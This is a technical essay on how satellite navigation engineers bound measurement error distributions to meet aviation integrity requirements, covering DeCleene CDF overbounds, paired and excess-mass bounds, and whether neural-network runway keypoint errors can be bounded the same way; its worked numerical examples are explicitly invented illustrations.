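# Overbounding error distributions, and whether neural perception errors can be overbounded

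## What does a navigation integrity requirement ask of an error distribution?

An aircraft can use satellites to guide its approach to a runway. A receiver on board measures its distance to several satellites and calculates its position from those distances. Each distance is slightly wrong, so the position is too. The error is usually a metre or two, which hardly matters, but a rare large error is dangerous if nobody notices it when the aircraft is in cloud and close to the ground. Navigation engineers call the trust that a crew can place in a position *integrity*, and they measure it by the probability that the position is dangerously wrong and no warning comes.

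That probability has to be too small to establish by counting failures. Engineers instead derive it from the probability distribution of the errors. When they don't know that distribution exactly, they replace it with an *overbound*, a simpler distribution that is provably more pessimistic. The method was developed for satellite signals. Camera-based landing systems, in which a neural network finds the runway in an image, have to meet the same requirement, but their errors are of a very different kind.

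### One approach, 150 seconds

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets technical standards for air navigation. Its *DFMC SBAS SARPs* (2018), a draft amendment to those standards, defines integrity as covering both the correctness of the information and the system's ability to warn the user in time. ICAO sets numerical integrity requirements for each kind of operation.

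In a Category I precision approach, satellite guidance can bring the aircraft down to about 200 feet before the crew must see the runway. By convention, the approach lasts 150 seconds. EUSPA's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023) lists ICAO's requirements for this approach. (EGNOS is the European system that checks GPS from the ground and broadcasts corrections; EUSPA is the EU agency that runs it.) The *alert limit*, the largest position error at which the operation is still safe, is 40 metres horizontally and 10 to 35 metres vertically, depending on the approach. If the error exceeds the limit, a warning must follow within six seconds. The *integrity risk*, the allowed probability that the error exceeds its limit without a timely warning, is 2×10⁻⁷ per approach, or one approach in five million.

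In *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, Thys, Macabiau and colleagues retrace how the figure of 2×10⁻⁷ was derived from an accident budget. Regulators accept one lost aircraft in 10⁸ approaches. Roughly ten incidents occur for each accident, so the budget for incidents is 10⁻⁷ per approach. Half of it goes to guidance that drops out and half to guidance that is wrong. Crews recover safely from most approaches with wrong guidance, so the allowance for wrong guidance from the whole navigation system is seven times larger, or 3.5×10⁻⁷. Onboard equipment uses up part of that, and ICAO allots 2×10⁻⁷ to the signals reaching the aircraft.

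A receiver doesn't know its true position, so it can't calculate its error and compare it with the alert limit. Instead, it computes a *protection level*, a bound on the position error that is recalculated continually in flight and should hold except with the allowed integrity risk. If the vertical alert limit is 35 metres and the protection level is 38 metres, the receiver declares the service unavailable and the crew must use something else. If the protection level is 20 metres, the approach goes ahead, although nobody on board knows the actual error. An error of 12 metres is within the bound. An error of 25 metres exceeds the bound but not the alert limit, and is called *misleading information*. An error of 40 metres exceeds both without any warning from the instruments. This is *hazardously misleading information*, which the system is designed to prevent.

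ICAO holds the designer of a satellite system to the stricter of the two tests. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) explains that an error beyond the protection level for more than 5.2 consecutive seconds counts against the 2×10⁻⁷ integrity risk limit, whether or not it reaches the alert limit. A designer could always pass this test by making the protection level enormous, but it would then exceed the alert limit and the service would never be available.

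### From measurement errors to a protection level

Call the error in the measured distance to satellite number *i* εᵢ. The receiver finds its position by a least-squares fit, and for small errors the fit turns the distance errors into a vertical position error *e* by a weighted sum:

e = S₁ε₁ + S₂ε₂ + … + Sₙεₙ

The weights S depend on where the satellites are in the sky and on how heavily the fit counts each one. The same holds for the north and east errors, with different weights. Trilles, Maliet and colleagues build their whole account in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* on this step, because bounding the position error first requires knowing how errors behave when scaled and added.

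The *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF, of an error gives, for each value, the probability that the error is at or below that value. It rises from 0 to 1, and the value at which it passes one half is the *median*. A distribution with a single peak is *unimodal*. The *tails* are the far ends of the distribution, where errors are large and the CDF is close to 0 or 1. When two independent errors add, the distribution of their sum is the *convolution* of the two distributions. The probability of each total is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs that produce it (10 metres may be 5 and 5, or 12 and −2). Convolution generally changes the shape of a distribution. For example, two flat distributions of equal width combine into a triangular one.

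The Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, is the convenient exception. Convolve two Gaussians and the result is a Gaussian again, with a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. So if the distance errors are independent Gaussians centred on zero with standard deviations σᵢ, the vertical error is also a Gaussian centred on zero, and its variance is

σ² = S₁²σ₁² + S₂²σ₂² + … + Sₙ²σₙ²

Each σᵢ already combines the satellite orbit and clock errors that remain after correction, the signal delay in the ionosphere and troposphere, and noise and reflections at the receiver. The protection level is K × σ, where K, the *K-factor*, is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability equal to the allowed integrity risk.

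For the approach above, Roturier and colleagues derive K by first assigning half of the 2×10⁻⁷ to failures in the satellites and ground system. This leaves 10⁻⁷ for the case in which everything works but the errors happen to be large. Nearly all of this goes to the vertical direction, where the margins are tightest, and only about 10⁻⁹ goes to the horizontal. Because errors change slowly, ICAO's experts treat two errors as independent only if they are at least 360 seconds apart, so a 150-second approach counts as a single draw from the distribution. The vertical error may therefore fall outside ±Kσ with probability 10⁻⁷, or 5×10⁻⁸ on each side, and the Gaussian CDF gives K = 5.33. The standard's lateral factor is 6.0.

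In an example with invented numbers, five satellites are in view, one straight overhead and four spaced evenly around the sky at 30 degrees above the horizon. The geometry gives the overhead satellite a weight of −2, so measuring its distance one metre too long makes the computed height two metres too low. Each of the others has a weight of ½. The standard deviation of the distance error is 1 metre for the overhead satellite and 1.5 metres for the rest. The vertical variance is then 4 × 1 + 4 × ¼ × 2.25 = 6.25, the standard deviation is 2.5 metres, and the protection level is 5.33 × 2.5 = 13.3 metres. This is below an alert limit of 35 metres but above one of 10 metres, even though the computed height is probably within 3 metres of the true height.

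If nothing else in the example changes, but the overhead satellite's error has a standard deviation of 5 metres instead of 1 on a random one in a thousand occasions, its standard deviation over all occasions rises from 1 metre to 1.01. Recomputing the protection level from that figure increases it by ten centimetres. A histogram of a few hundred errors would look much the same as before. But on the bad occasions, the vertical error has a standard deviation of about 10 metres and exceeds the protection level nearly one time in five. The overall probability of misleading information is then about 1.8×10⁻⁴, roughly 1,800 times the allowance.

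So the σ in the formula K × σ must give a Gaussian that is still pessimistic more than five standard deviations out, even if that σ does not describe the errors well. Trilles and colleagues point out that real distance errors generally do not follow a Gaussian in the tails. Checking each satellite's errors only at the point that corresponds to the allowed risk is not enough, because the position can still fail when every distance passes that check. Roturier and colleagues add that the errors may not centre on zero, and that a provider may lack the data to demonstrate the distribution. ICAO's experts looked for a general recipe, found none that suited every system, and decided in June 2000 to leave it to each designer to show that the broadcast standard deviations meet the requirement.

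Operating experience provides only limited evidence that the requirement is met. ESSP's *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026), from the company that operates the service, records no integrity event in the year for approaches of this type, and at no monitoring station did the vertical error exceed 0.40 of the protection level. If errors were exactly Gaussian with the broadcast standard deviations, the largest error at a single station would typically have reached about four-fifths of the protection level, so the broadcast values look conservative. But with one independent error every 360 seconds, a year provides only about 88,000 per station. The 27 stations together provide 2.4 million, or effectively fewer if errors at different stations are related. An event with a probability of one in ten million would most likely be missing from such a record, so an argument about the tail of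 the distribution is also needed.

### Nominal errors and faults

The stated distribution only has to cover *nominal errors*. Engineers treat *faults*, such as a jump in a satellite clock or a corrupted correction from a ground station, as separate events with their own probabilities, because no reasonable bell curve would include them.

The two get different treatment. For nominal errors the distribution itself carries the burden, through K and σ. For faults the designer multiplies two numbers, the probability that the fault occurs and the probability that the monitoring equipment misses it. If ground failures occur in one approach out of ten thousand and their allowance is 10⁻⁷, the monitors may miss at most one in a thousand. ICAO writes the same division into an additional condition for Category I approaches with a vertical alert limit above 10 metres. EUSPA gives the figures: under nominal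 conditions the vertical error may exceed 10 metres with a probability of less than 10⁻⁷ per approach, while with a failure somewhere in the system it may exceed 15 metres with a probability of less than 10⁻⁵. (Errors that really had the 2.5-metre standard deviation of the example would break the 10-metre condition. Actual nominal errors have to be a good deal narrower than the pessimistic distribution that stands in for them.)

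The boundary between nominal errors and faults is partly the engineer's choice. The engineer could include the bad occasions from the example in the nominal distribution, which would then have to be much wider, or declare them a fault with a probability of one in a thousand and build a monitor to catch them. Either is legitimate. But the integrity argument fails if an error is too large for the nominal distribution and also missing from the list of faults, because then no part of the risk budget accounts for it.

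### The same requirement with a camera

Satellite signals are weak, and interference near airports can interrupt them. Cameras are immune to this interference, and a runway is a large object with well-surveyed corners, so vision is an attractive backup.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate a camera's *pose*, its position and orientation relative to the runway, from an image of the runway. A neural network predicts the pixel positions of a few *keypoints*, features such as the four runway corners whose locations on the ground are known. For each prediction, it also outputs a standard deviation, called the *predicted uncertainty*. A least-squares fit then searches for the pose from which the keypoints would appear closest to their predicted positions, giving more weight to those with a smaller predicted uncertainty.

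For small errors, the pose error is again approximately a weighted sum, this time of pixel errors. If those are Gaussian, the nominal part of the protection level is again a K-factor times a standard deviation. Bruvik and colleagues add a margin for a corner that the network misplaces and the monitor fails to detect. They simulated a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with pixel errors that had a standard deviation of one pixel. At a distance of 2 kilometres, with the aircraft's orientation supplied by other instruments, the protection levels were about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height, but up to 140 metres along the track. The risk budget was 10⁻⁵, fifty times looser than 2×10⁻⁷. Even so, the sideways and vertical figures are small enough to make the idea worth pursuing.

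But the simulation drew its pixel errors from a Gaussian, so it shows what the geometry allows, not how networks err. Protection levels scale in proportion to the pixel standard deviation, so if the predicted uncertainty is half what it should be, the protection level is too. Satellite operators have years of monitoring data on faults. Bruvik and colleagues had no comparable data for keypoints and assumed that each corner fails independently with a probability of 10⁻⁴. They say that operational use would require bounding the real fault rate and checking the predicted uncertainties.

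The nominal distribution is likely to cause problems too. Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022), in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, trace how noise in pixel brightness leads to errors in feature location, and then in the pose. Even with a conventional corner detector, the location errors are often constant offsets rather than random scatter, sometimes for more than half of the features in an image. These errors also change with the lighting, so each feature may have its own error distribution. A neural network can output a distribution to express its confidence, but in 2022 Zhu and colleagues knew of no tool that could guarantee the integrity of a position derived from that output.

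The satellite navigation argument relies on an error distribution that stays pessimistic far into the tail, out to probabilities of about one in ten million. A neural network's predicted uncertainty doesn't provide that assurance, because it estimates how large the error is likely to be, which describes the middle of the distribution. We don't yet know whether anyone can find a distribution for these errors that is simple enough to carry through the weighted sum and can be shown to be pessimistic in the tail, or what guarantees a landing system could still provide without one.

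## How does one Gaussian bound carry over from measurements to position?

The provider of a satellite service can study the error in each measured distance, but it can't know which satellites a particular aircraft will use or what weights the receiver's fit will give them. So it needs a test that it can apply to each distance separately and that still guarantees a bound on the position error for every aircraft.

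Suppose the vertical error may exceed 5.33 standard deviations with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷. Checking that each distance error exceeds 5.33 of its own standard deviations no more often than that does not guarantee that the vertical error meets the requirement. Rife, Walter and Blanch (2004), in *Overbounding SBAS and GBAS Error Distributions with Excess-Mass Functions*, call this check *tail bounding*.

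Trilles and colleagues give a counterexample with the seven GPS satellites above Toulouse at midnight on 3 September 2002. They set every standard deviation to 1 and pick seven distance errors, all smaller than 5.33, so every satellite passes, yet the vertical error exceeds the protection level. This can happen because the protection level combines the standard deviations by adding their squares, while errors that all shift the height in the same direction add directly. In the invented example with five satellites, if every error is three standard deviations in the worst direction, the vertical error is 2 × 3 + 4 × ½ × 4.5 = 15 metres, which also exceeds the protection level of 13.3 metres.

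The test doesn't ensure that such an unlucky set of errors is rare enough to ignore. Suppose each of the five errors is negligible except on a random one in a thousand occasions, when it is exactly five standard deviations, up or down. No error reaches 5.33 standard deviations, so all five pass. But when the overhead satellite and one of the others have these large errors at once, and both shift the vertical position in the same direction, the vertical error is 10 + 3.75 = 13.75 metres. This happens with a probability of about 2×10⁻⁶, which is twenty times the allowance.

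A stricter test requires the bounding distribution to have the higher probability density at every point beyond the protection level. The invented errors also pass this test. As Rife and colleagues explain, measurement errors of all sizes, including moderate ones, contribute to the tail of the position error, so no test of the measurement tails alone can control it.

### A bound at every point

The engineer Bruce DeCleene published the first test that works in 2000. It compares the two distributions everywhere. Let F be the CDF of the true error and F_O the CDF of the proposed bound, both with a median of zero. The bound is a *CDF overbound* if

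F_O(x) ≥ F(x) for every x below 0, and

F_O(x) ≤ F(x) for every x from 0 upwards.

At a negative x, the CDF is the probability of an error further to the left. At a positive x, the probability of an error further to the right is one minus the CDF, so the inequality reverses. In both cases, the bound must have at least as much probability beyond x as the true error has, for every x. The definition doesn't include the protection level, so the provider can check the condition without knowing anything about the aircraft.

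A Gaussian with the same standard deviation does not bound the errors that occasionally reach five standard deviations. These errors exceed 4.9 standard deviations once in a thousand draws, whereas a Gaussian does so about once in a million.

Overbounding has two useful properties. First, if B overbounds A and C overbounds B, then C overbounds A. Second, a Gaussian overbounds every narrower Gaussian with the same centre, so a provider who overestimates a standard deviation is still safe. Rife and colleagues point out that the second property does not hold for every kind of bound that engineers have proposed since.

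### Why the bound survives addition

DeCleene's theorem applies to independent errors whose distributions are symmetric about zero and have a single peak there. If each error has an overbound that is also symmetric and single-peaked, then any weighted sum of the errors is overbounded by the same weighted sum of their overbounds.

Trilles and colleagues prove this with an integral over the two CDFs. *Lower bounds for tails of sums of independent symmetric random variables* (Mattner, 2018) uses a shorter proof, which also makes it easier to see where each assumption is used. Let X and Y be the errors, and O_X and O_Y their overbounds.

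Giving an error a weight of 3 stretches both its distribution and its overbound threefold, so the inequalities still hold. A negative weight also swaps the left and right sides of both distributions, which makes no difference if they are symmetric.

Suppose O_X and O_Y overbound the errors X and Y. We can show that O_X + O_Y overbounds X + Y by replacing one error at a time. If X + O_Y overbounds X + Y, and O_X + O_Y overbounds X + O_Y, the result follows because overbounding is transitive.

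Take the replacement of Y by O_Y. Choose any limit t and ask how likely X + Y is to stay within ±t. If Y happens to equal v, the sum stays within the limit only when X falls in a window of width 2t centred on −v. If Y equals −v, the window is centred on +v. *Because X is symmetric*, both windows catch the same probability:

g(v) = P(v − t ≤ X ≤ v + t)

So the probability that X + Y stays within ±t is the average of g(v) over all the possible sizes v of Y.

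As v grows, the window slides away from zero, gaining probability at its outer edge and losing it at its inner edge. If f is the density of X, g changes at the rate f(v + t) − f(v − t). The outer edge is always at least as far from zero as the inner one. Because X is symmetric and has a single peak, f(v + t) is therefore never greater than f(v − t), so g never increases.

The overbound O_Y is at least as likely as Y to exceed any given magnitude, so averaging g over O_Y instead of Y shifts weight towards larger v, where g is smaller or the same. For every t, X + O_Y is therefore no more likely than X + Y to fall within ±t. Both sums are symmetric because Y and O_Y are symmetric too, so the probability outside ±t splits equally between the two tails. This gives DeCleene's two inequalities.

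The same argument lets us replace X by O_X. This time O_Y slides through the window, so it must also have a single peak. With more than two errors, the sum of all the others plays the role of X. This sum is symmetric with a single peak because each symmetric, single-peaked distribution is a mixture of flat distributions centred on zero. The sum of two errors with such flat distributions has a triangular or trapezoidal distribution, and any mixture of those is symmetric with a single peak.

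In 1948 the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum introduced *peakedness*, which *Peakedness and peakedness ordering in symmetric distributions* (Elbarmi and Mukerjee, 2009) describes as one of many ways to measure how spread out a random quantity is. One symmetric distribution is less peaked than another if its values are at least as likely to lie beyond every distance from its centre. For symmetric errors this is exactly DeCleene's relation, and Birnbaum had already proved that sums of independent, single-peaked variables preserve it. Mattner extends the theorem to variables that take only evenly spaced values, such as measurements that an instrument rounds to a fixed step.

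### Why the bound is usually a Gaussian

Any symmetric, single-peaked bound would satisfy the theorem, but a Gaussian is chosen for practical reasons. Blanch, Liu and Walter (2021), in *Gaussian Bounding Improvements and an Analysis of the Bias-Sigma Tradeoff*, point out that integrity messages travel over low-capacity channels, which probably couldn't carry a complete CDF of every error. The receiver would also have to convolve the distributions of up to a hundred error sources, which is likely too much computation even for future receivers.

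With Gaussian overbounds, the provider broadcasts one number per measurement, the standard deviation σ, and the receiver computes K × σ as if the errors were Gaussian. The theorem justifies this even when they aren't, as long as they meet the conditions.

The permission can be expensive. Take the earlier example in which the overhead satellite's error has a standard deviation of 1 metre, except on one occasion in a thousand, when it is 5 metres. The resulting distribution is symmetric with a single peak, so the theorem applies. But far enough out, almost all the remaining probability comes from the bad occasions, and a Gaussian that stays above it everywhere needs a standard deviation of 5 metres. The protection level becomes

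5.33 × √(4 × 25 + 2.25) = 54 metres

The protection level computed from the ordinary standard deviation was about 13.4 metres, which is far too small. Because this distribution is invented, we can calculate the exact protection level, which the vertical error exceeds with a probability of 10⁻⁷. It is 39 metres. The protection level from the overbound is safe but about 15 metres larger than necessary. Both the exact level and the overbound's level exceed the 35-metre alert limit, so the designer would probably do better to treat the bad occasions as a fault.

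The tails of real error distributions may fall more slowly than any Gaussian's, in which case no Gaussian satisfies the inequalities everywhere. Engineers then check the inequalities only up to some point beyond the allowed risk, and this shortcut needs its own justification.

### Errors that are off centre

Real measurement errors are never exactly centred on zero. Trilles and colleagues name delays in the lower atmosphere, signal reflections and differences between receiver channels as causes of a constant offset, or *bias*. The provider would correct for these offsets if it knew them, but at best it knows a limit on their size.

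Ignoring them can break the bound even when doing so seems harmless. In the five-satellite example, suppose each error has a constant offset of one broadcast standard deviation, with Gaussian scatter around it of only 0.7 broadcast standard deviations. Each measurement seems safe on its own, because it exceeds 5.33 broadcast standard deviations only about three times in ten billion, and the broadcast Gaussian overstates the probability of larger errors everywhere beyond 3.33 standard deviations on the side of the offset. But if the offsets all push the height the same way, they add up to 5 metres, while the scatter combines to only 1.75 metres. The vertical error then exceeds the 13.3-metre protection level with a probability of about 10⁻⁶, ten times the allowance. DeCleene's definition would have ruled this case out, because its inequalities fail near zero, which a check of the tails alone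 would miss.

The remedy is to split each error into its offset and a remainder centred on zero. The theorem covers the remainders, provided each error is symmetric about its own median. The offsets have unknown signs, so the receiver has to assume that they all push the same way. If μᵢ is the known limit on the offset of measurement *i*, the protection level is

K × σ + |S₁|μ₁ + |S₂|μ₂ + … + |Sₙ|μₙ

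where σ now combines the standard deviations of the remainders. In the example that makes 5.33 × 1.75 + 5 = 14.3 metres.

This requires a second number for each measurement, and the satellite augmentation systems now in service have no room for it in their messages, according to Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*. DeCleene's alternative is to hide the offsets in the standard deviation, by multiplying the unbiased protection level by

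1 + (√n / K) × (largest value of μᵢ/σᵢ)

The factor √n appears because a sum of *n* positive numbers is at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squares. The multiplier is therefore safe for every satellite geometry. In the example it gives 14.9 metres, not much larger than before. But with twenty measurements and offsets as large as one standard deviation, the multiplier is 1.84, and Maliet and colleagues say that the approach often makes protection levels too large to be useful.

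Zhu and colleagues found constant offsets in camera images. These offsets would need the same allowance, so a designer would have to find a trustworthy limit on them before using a Gaussian overbound.

### Errors with two peaks, or a lopsided one

The need for a single peak is less intuitive. In an example from Mattner, one measurement is always 1 metre too high or too low, with equal probability, and another is always perfect. The bound treats both as 1 metre too high or too low, so it is at least as pessimistic as the truth for each measurement alone. When the errors are added, the true sum is always 1 metre off, but the two errors in the bound cancel half the time. The bound therefore gives a probability of ½ for an error of at least 1 metre, when the true probability is 1.

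In terms of the proof, the window slid towards a peak instead of away from one, and caught more probability as it moved.

That bound has two peaks, but a Gaussian bound, which has only one, doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. Suppose two independent errors are each zero with a probability of 68.3% and otherwise 1 metre, up or down. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre overbounds each of them. Their sum is at least 1 metre in size with a probability of 48.4%, slightly more than the 48.0% for the sum of the two Gaussians.

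Extra peaks do little damage when the errors are symmetric, because of a theorem that A. R. Pruss proved in 1997 and Mattner cites. If all the errors and bounds are symmetric and independent, the true probability of a large sum is at most twice the probability computed from the bounds, however many peaks there are. A designer who is confident that the errors are symmetric, but not that each has a single peak, could therefore halve the allowed risk in the calculation. This raises K from 5.33 to about 5.45 and the protection level in the five-satellite example from 13.3 to 13.6 metres. If only one error has several peaks, no adjustment is needed as long as that error is symmetric and the bounds are Gaussian. The proof can replace that error with its bound first, and then only the other errors need a single peak.

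Losing the symmetry is much more serious. An error that is zero half the time and otherwise positive, with the size of a Gaussian draw, has a CDF that satisfies DeCleene's inequalities. Maliet and colleagues base their analysis of lopsided errors on this extreme case. The error's average is 0.4 of the Gaussian's standard deviations above zero. If a hundred such errors enter the position with equal weights, their total averages 40 of those standard deviations, and the Gaussian protection level is 53. The total exceeds that level more than once in a hundred times, although the formula is meant to keep the rate below one in ten million. More measurements make the failure worse, because the total's average grows in proportion to the number of errors, while the Gaussian bound grows only in proportion to its square root.

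Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* notes that errors from reflections and atmospheric delays can be lopsided for physical reasons, with differently shaped distributions on the positive and negative sides. Real data also often show extra peaks at low probabilities, and it is hard to tell whether these are real or due to too few samples. A designer can handle such shapes by bounding each side of the error separately, but this usually makes the protection level larger.

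### One direction, independent errors

For the bound to carry over, the errors must also be independent of each other, even if each is symmetric and single-peaked. If the five errors in the example always rose and fell together in the worst combination, the vertical standard deviation would be 5 metres instead of 2.5, and the vertical error would exceed 13.3 metres about once in 130 times. Inside GNSS describes independence between satellites as virtually never true, since neighbouring signals cross the same atmosphere and reflect from the same surroundings.

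The theorem also bounds only one direction at a time. The errors in height and sideways position are each a weighted sum of measurement errors, but the total horizontal distance from the true position is not. According to Trilles and colleagues, there is no theory of overbounding in several dimensions. *Pseudo-range errors and the integrity risk overbounding* (Nikiforov, 2017) proposes two separate bounds for the risk in the horizontal plane.

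Statisticians have part of a theory for bounding errors in two dimensions. They call one distribution in the plane more peaked than another if it gives at least as much probability to every convex region that is symmetric about the centre. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), a review, shows that adding independent errors preserves this relation if their densities are symmetric and *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Gaussian and flat distributions both qualify. A circle around the centre is one such region, so for satellite errors of this kind the position error should fall outside a given circle no more often than the Gaussian calculation predicts. The receiver would still have to compute that probability, and it could not use K × σ, because the length of a two-dimensional Gaussian error is not itself Gaussian. For a landing, the receiver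 can avoid this difficulty by bounding the sideways and vertical errors separately.

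## How are biased, skewed and multi-peaked errors bounded?

Collected errors often lack the symmetry and single peak that DeCleene's theorem requires, partly because engineers pool measurements from different circumstances. Inside GNSS shows this with ten million simulated errors, each drawn from one of five Gaussians, four of which are centred above zero. Each Gaussian is symmetric, but the pooled histogram is lopsided and has humps at 2.5 and 5.5.

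*Paired overbounding and application to GPS augmentation* (Rife, Pullen and colleagues, 2004) removes DeCleene's conditions on the shape of the error distribution by using two bounding distributions instead of one. Its theorem allows errors to be biased, skewed or multi-peaked. *Paired overbounding for nonideal LAAS and WAAS error distributions* (Rife, Pullen and colleagues, 2006) describes the two distributions as an envelope around each satellite's error.

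### A bound on each side

Let F be the CDF of the true error, and F_L and F_R the CDFs of a left and a right bound. The two bounds are a *paired overbound* if

F_L(x) ≥ F(x) ≥ F_R(x) for every x.

For every x, the left bound is at least as likely as the true error to fall below x, and the right bound is at least as likely as the true error to fall above x. Because these inequalities keep the same direction for every x, the three distributions do not need a common centre. DeCleene's method requires the error and its bound to have the same median, because its inequalities switch direction there.

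To see why the pair survives addition, draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and read off the value at which each of the three CDFs reaches *u*. The highest CDF gets there first, so the three values come out in the order

L ≤ X ≤ R

on every draw, and each has its correct distribution. Draw a second, independent number for another error Y and its bounds. Adding the two sets of inequalities gives

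L_X + L_Y ≤ X + Y ≤ R_X + R_Y,

again on every draw, so the sums of the bounds enclose the sum of the errors. The argument works for any shape. It needs independence only so that the receiver can calculate the distribution of R_X + R_Y by convolution. Trilles and colleagues reach the same result by replacing one error at a time inside the convolution integral.

A negative weight reverses the bounds. Multiplying L ≤ X ≤ R by −2 gives −2R ≤ −2X ≤ −2L, so the right bound supplies the left one. The weights in a position calculation have both signs, and they change as the satellites move. A receiver could swap the bounds whenever a weight is negative, but the provider would then have to describe both bounds for every measurement. The usual solution is a symmetric pair, in which the left bound is the mirror image of the right one, so swapping them changes nothing and only the size of each weight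 matters.

In practice the pair consists of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σᵢ, one centred on −bᵢ and the other on +bᵢ. The right bound on the position error is then also Gaussian. Its mean is the sum of the terms |Sᵢ|bᵢ, and its variance is the sum of the terms Sᵢ²σᵢ². The protection level is

K × σ + |S₁|b₁ + |S₂|b₂ + … + |Sₙ|bₙ.

The same formula applies to symmetric errors with unknown offsets. The shifts add directly, and the standard deviations add in quadrature. Here the shift bᵢ must also cover any irregularity in the shape of the error distribution.

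The pair bounds a plain offset with no unnecessary margin if the shift equals the largest possible offset. Rife and colleagues allowed every satellite an offset of up to 10 centimetres and simulated the worst satellite geometries at ten locations in the United States and Europe. They had to multiply the broadcast standard deviation by only 1.18 to cover the offsets. They also bounded a two-peaked model of signal reflections with over 40% less inflation than an earlier analysis had prescribed.

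### Why Gaussian pairs need large shifts

The right bound must have a heavier right tail and a lighter left tail than the true error. A Gaussian has equal tails, so it can meet both conditions only if it is shifted to the right.

Even that may not be enough. If the true error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, both bounds in the pair must have a standard deviation of exactly 1. Wherever the right bound is centred, it eventually falls below the error's right tail if it is narrower than the error, and eventually exceeds the error's left tail if it is wider. In their 2004 paper on excess mass, Rife and colleagues show such a failure with bounds 1.8 times as wide as the error.

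Overestimating σ can therefore break the definition, which never happens with a Gaussian CDF overbound. The protection level is still safe if the provider has bounded the error's shape and overestimates only its width, because the pair with the true σ is valid and a larger σ gives a larger protection level. Rife and colleagues therefore recommend bounding the shape at the true width, then using the largest width the error could have.

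Taken strictly, the definition rules out a Gaussian pair for any finite sample. The sample's CDF is zero below its smallest error, so the right bound's CDF would have to be zero there too, which is impossible for a Gaussian. Inside GNSS warns that a pair fitted to real data may need a shift orders of magnitude larger than the sample mean. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, also find that Gaussian pairs typically need large shifts, and *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) calls the conditions stringent for finite real-world data.

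### A second peak 20 pixels away

A neural network that locates four runway corners in an image outputs eight pixel coordinates. Suppose that in 99% of cases the error in a coordinate is Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 pixel. In the other 1%, the network mistakes another edge for the runway's, as real detectors sometimes do, and the error is Gaussian with a mean of 20 pixels and the same standard deviation. These numbers are invented to illustrate each method.

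Write Φ for the CDF of the standard Gaussian. The CDF of the error is

F(x) = 0.99 Φ(x) + 0.01 Φ(x − 20).

Far to the left, almost all the remaining probability comes from the main peak. The right bound's CDF must stay below the error's CDF there, so the bound's standard deviation can't exceed 1. Far to the right, almost all the remaining probability comes from the second peak. The right bound must have more probability in that tail than the error does, so its standard deviation can't be less than 1 either and must be exactly 1.

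The shift must then be at least 20 pixels. With a shift of 19, for example, the bound has more probability than the true error beyond 20 pixels, but less beyond about 24. Making the second peak rarer doesn't reduce the required shift. If the peak occurs once in a million images, a bound with a shift of 19 still fails beyond about 33 pixels. The true error is almost never that large, but the definition requires the bound to hold at every x.

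The left bound must be centred on −20 because the pair has to be symmetric. Without that requirement, it could be a standard Gaussian centred on zero.

Now add eight such errors, all independent and each with a weight of 1. The paired bounds have means of ±160 and a standard deviation of √8, or 2.83 pixels. For a risk of 10⁻⁷, the protection level is

8 × 20 + 5.33 × 2.83 = 175 pixels.

Since the example is invented, we can also compute the exact level, which is 83 pixels. Four of the eight errors come from the second peak with a probability of 6.7×10⁻⁷, and five do with a probability of 5×10⁻⁹, so the exact level is a little above 4 × 20 = 80 pixels. The paired bound treats all eight errors as 20 pixels off every time, although the probability of that is 10⁻¹⁶.

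The gap widens as the second peak becomes rarer, because the exact level falls while the strict pair gives 175 pixels in every case. The exact level is 41 pixels at one in ten thousand and about 15 pixels at one in a billion, the same as if there were no second peak. Engineers can avoid such a loose bound by setting aside a tiny probability about which they assume nothing, a technique developed for heavy tails, or by treating the second peak as a fault.

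### Allowing more than 100% probability

Much of the strict pair's cost is unnecessary. The protection level depends only on the right tail of the right bound and the left tail of the left bound. Rife and colleagues relax the conditions on the other two tails by letting each bound have a total probability, or *mass*, slightly greater than one. For a mass M, the right bound must satisfy

M × P(R > x) ≥ P(X > x) for every x,

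and the left bound must satisfy the mirror image of this condition. Far to the left, the bound's side of the inequality approaches M and the true error's side approaches 1. This leaves room for a right bound with a heavy left tail, and it also makes a Gaussian pair possible for a finite sample.

The convolution proof still works, because it requires densities to be non-negative but not to integrate to one. The masses multiply, so for *n* errors that each have mass M, the receiver must divide the allowed risk by Mⁿ before computing K. A mass of 1.0025 raises K for eight errors by less than 0.01.

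In the two-peaked example, this small excess reduces the shift from 20 pixels to about 8.7. The standard deviation grows to 4.4 pixels, but the protection level drops from 175 to 136 pixels. Removing the shift entirely gives a Gaussian bound centred on zero with a standard deviation of 7.4 pixels. The true error exceeds −1.8 pixels 96% of the time, but this wider Gaussian does so only 60% of the time, so its mass must be at least 1.62. Over eight errors, the mass multiplies to 47, which raises K from 5.33 to 5.99 and gives a protection level of 126 pixels.

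Rife and colleagues compared several methods on data with offsets, heavy tails and stray values. They found that excess-mass pairs worked best overall, assuming similar errors at all satellites and no limit on what the provider can broadcast. The main weakness of excess-mass pairs is sensitivity to outliers. A single stray value added to an otherwise Gaussian sample inflated these bounds much more than it inflated a *moment bound*.

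A moment bound compares averages instead of CDFs. For every number *t*, the average of e^(tX) must be no greater when X is the true error than when X follows the bounding distribution. For independent errors, the average for a sum is the product of the separate averages, so bounds on the separate errors combine into a bound on their sum, whatever the shapes of the distributions. Raytheon developed the method for WAAS, the American counterpart of EGNOS, and Rubin and Schempp (2005) describe it in a patent application, *Methods and apparatus for evaluating operational integrity of a data processing system*.

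The receiver needs a probability, though, not an average. It can use the fact that e^(t(X − h)) is at least 1 whenever X exceeds a limit *h*, if *t* is positive. This gives

P(X > h) ≤ e^(−th) × average of e^(tX).

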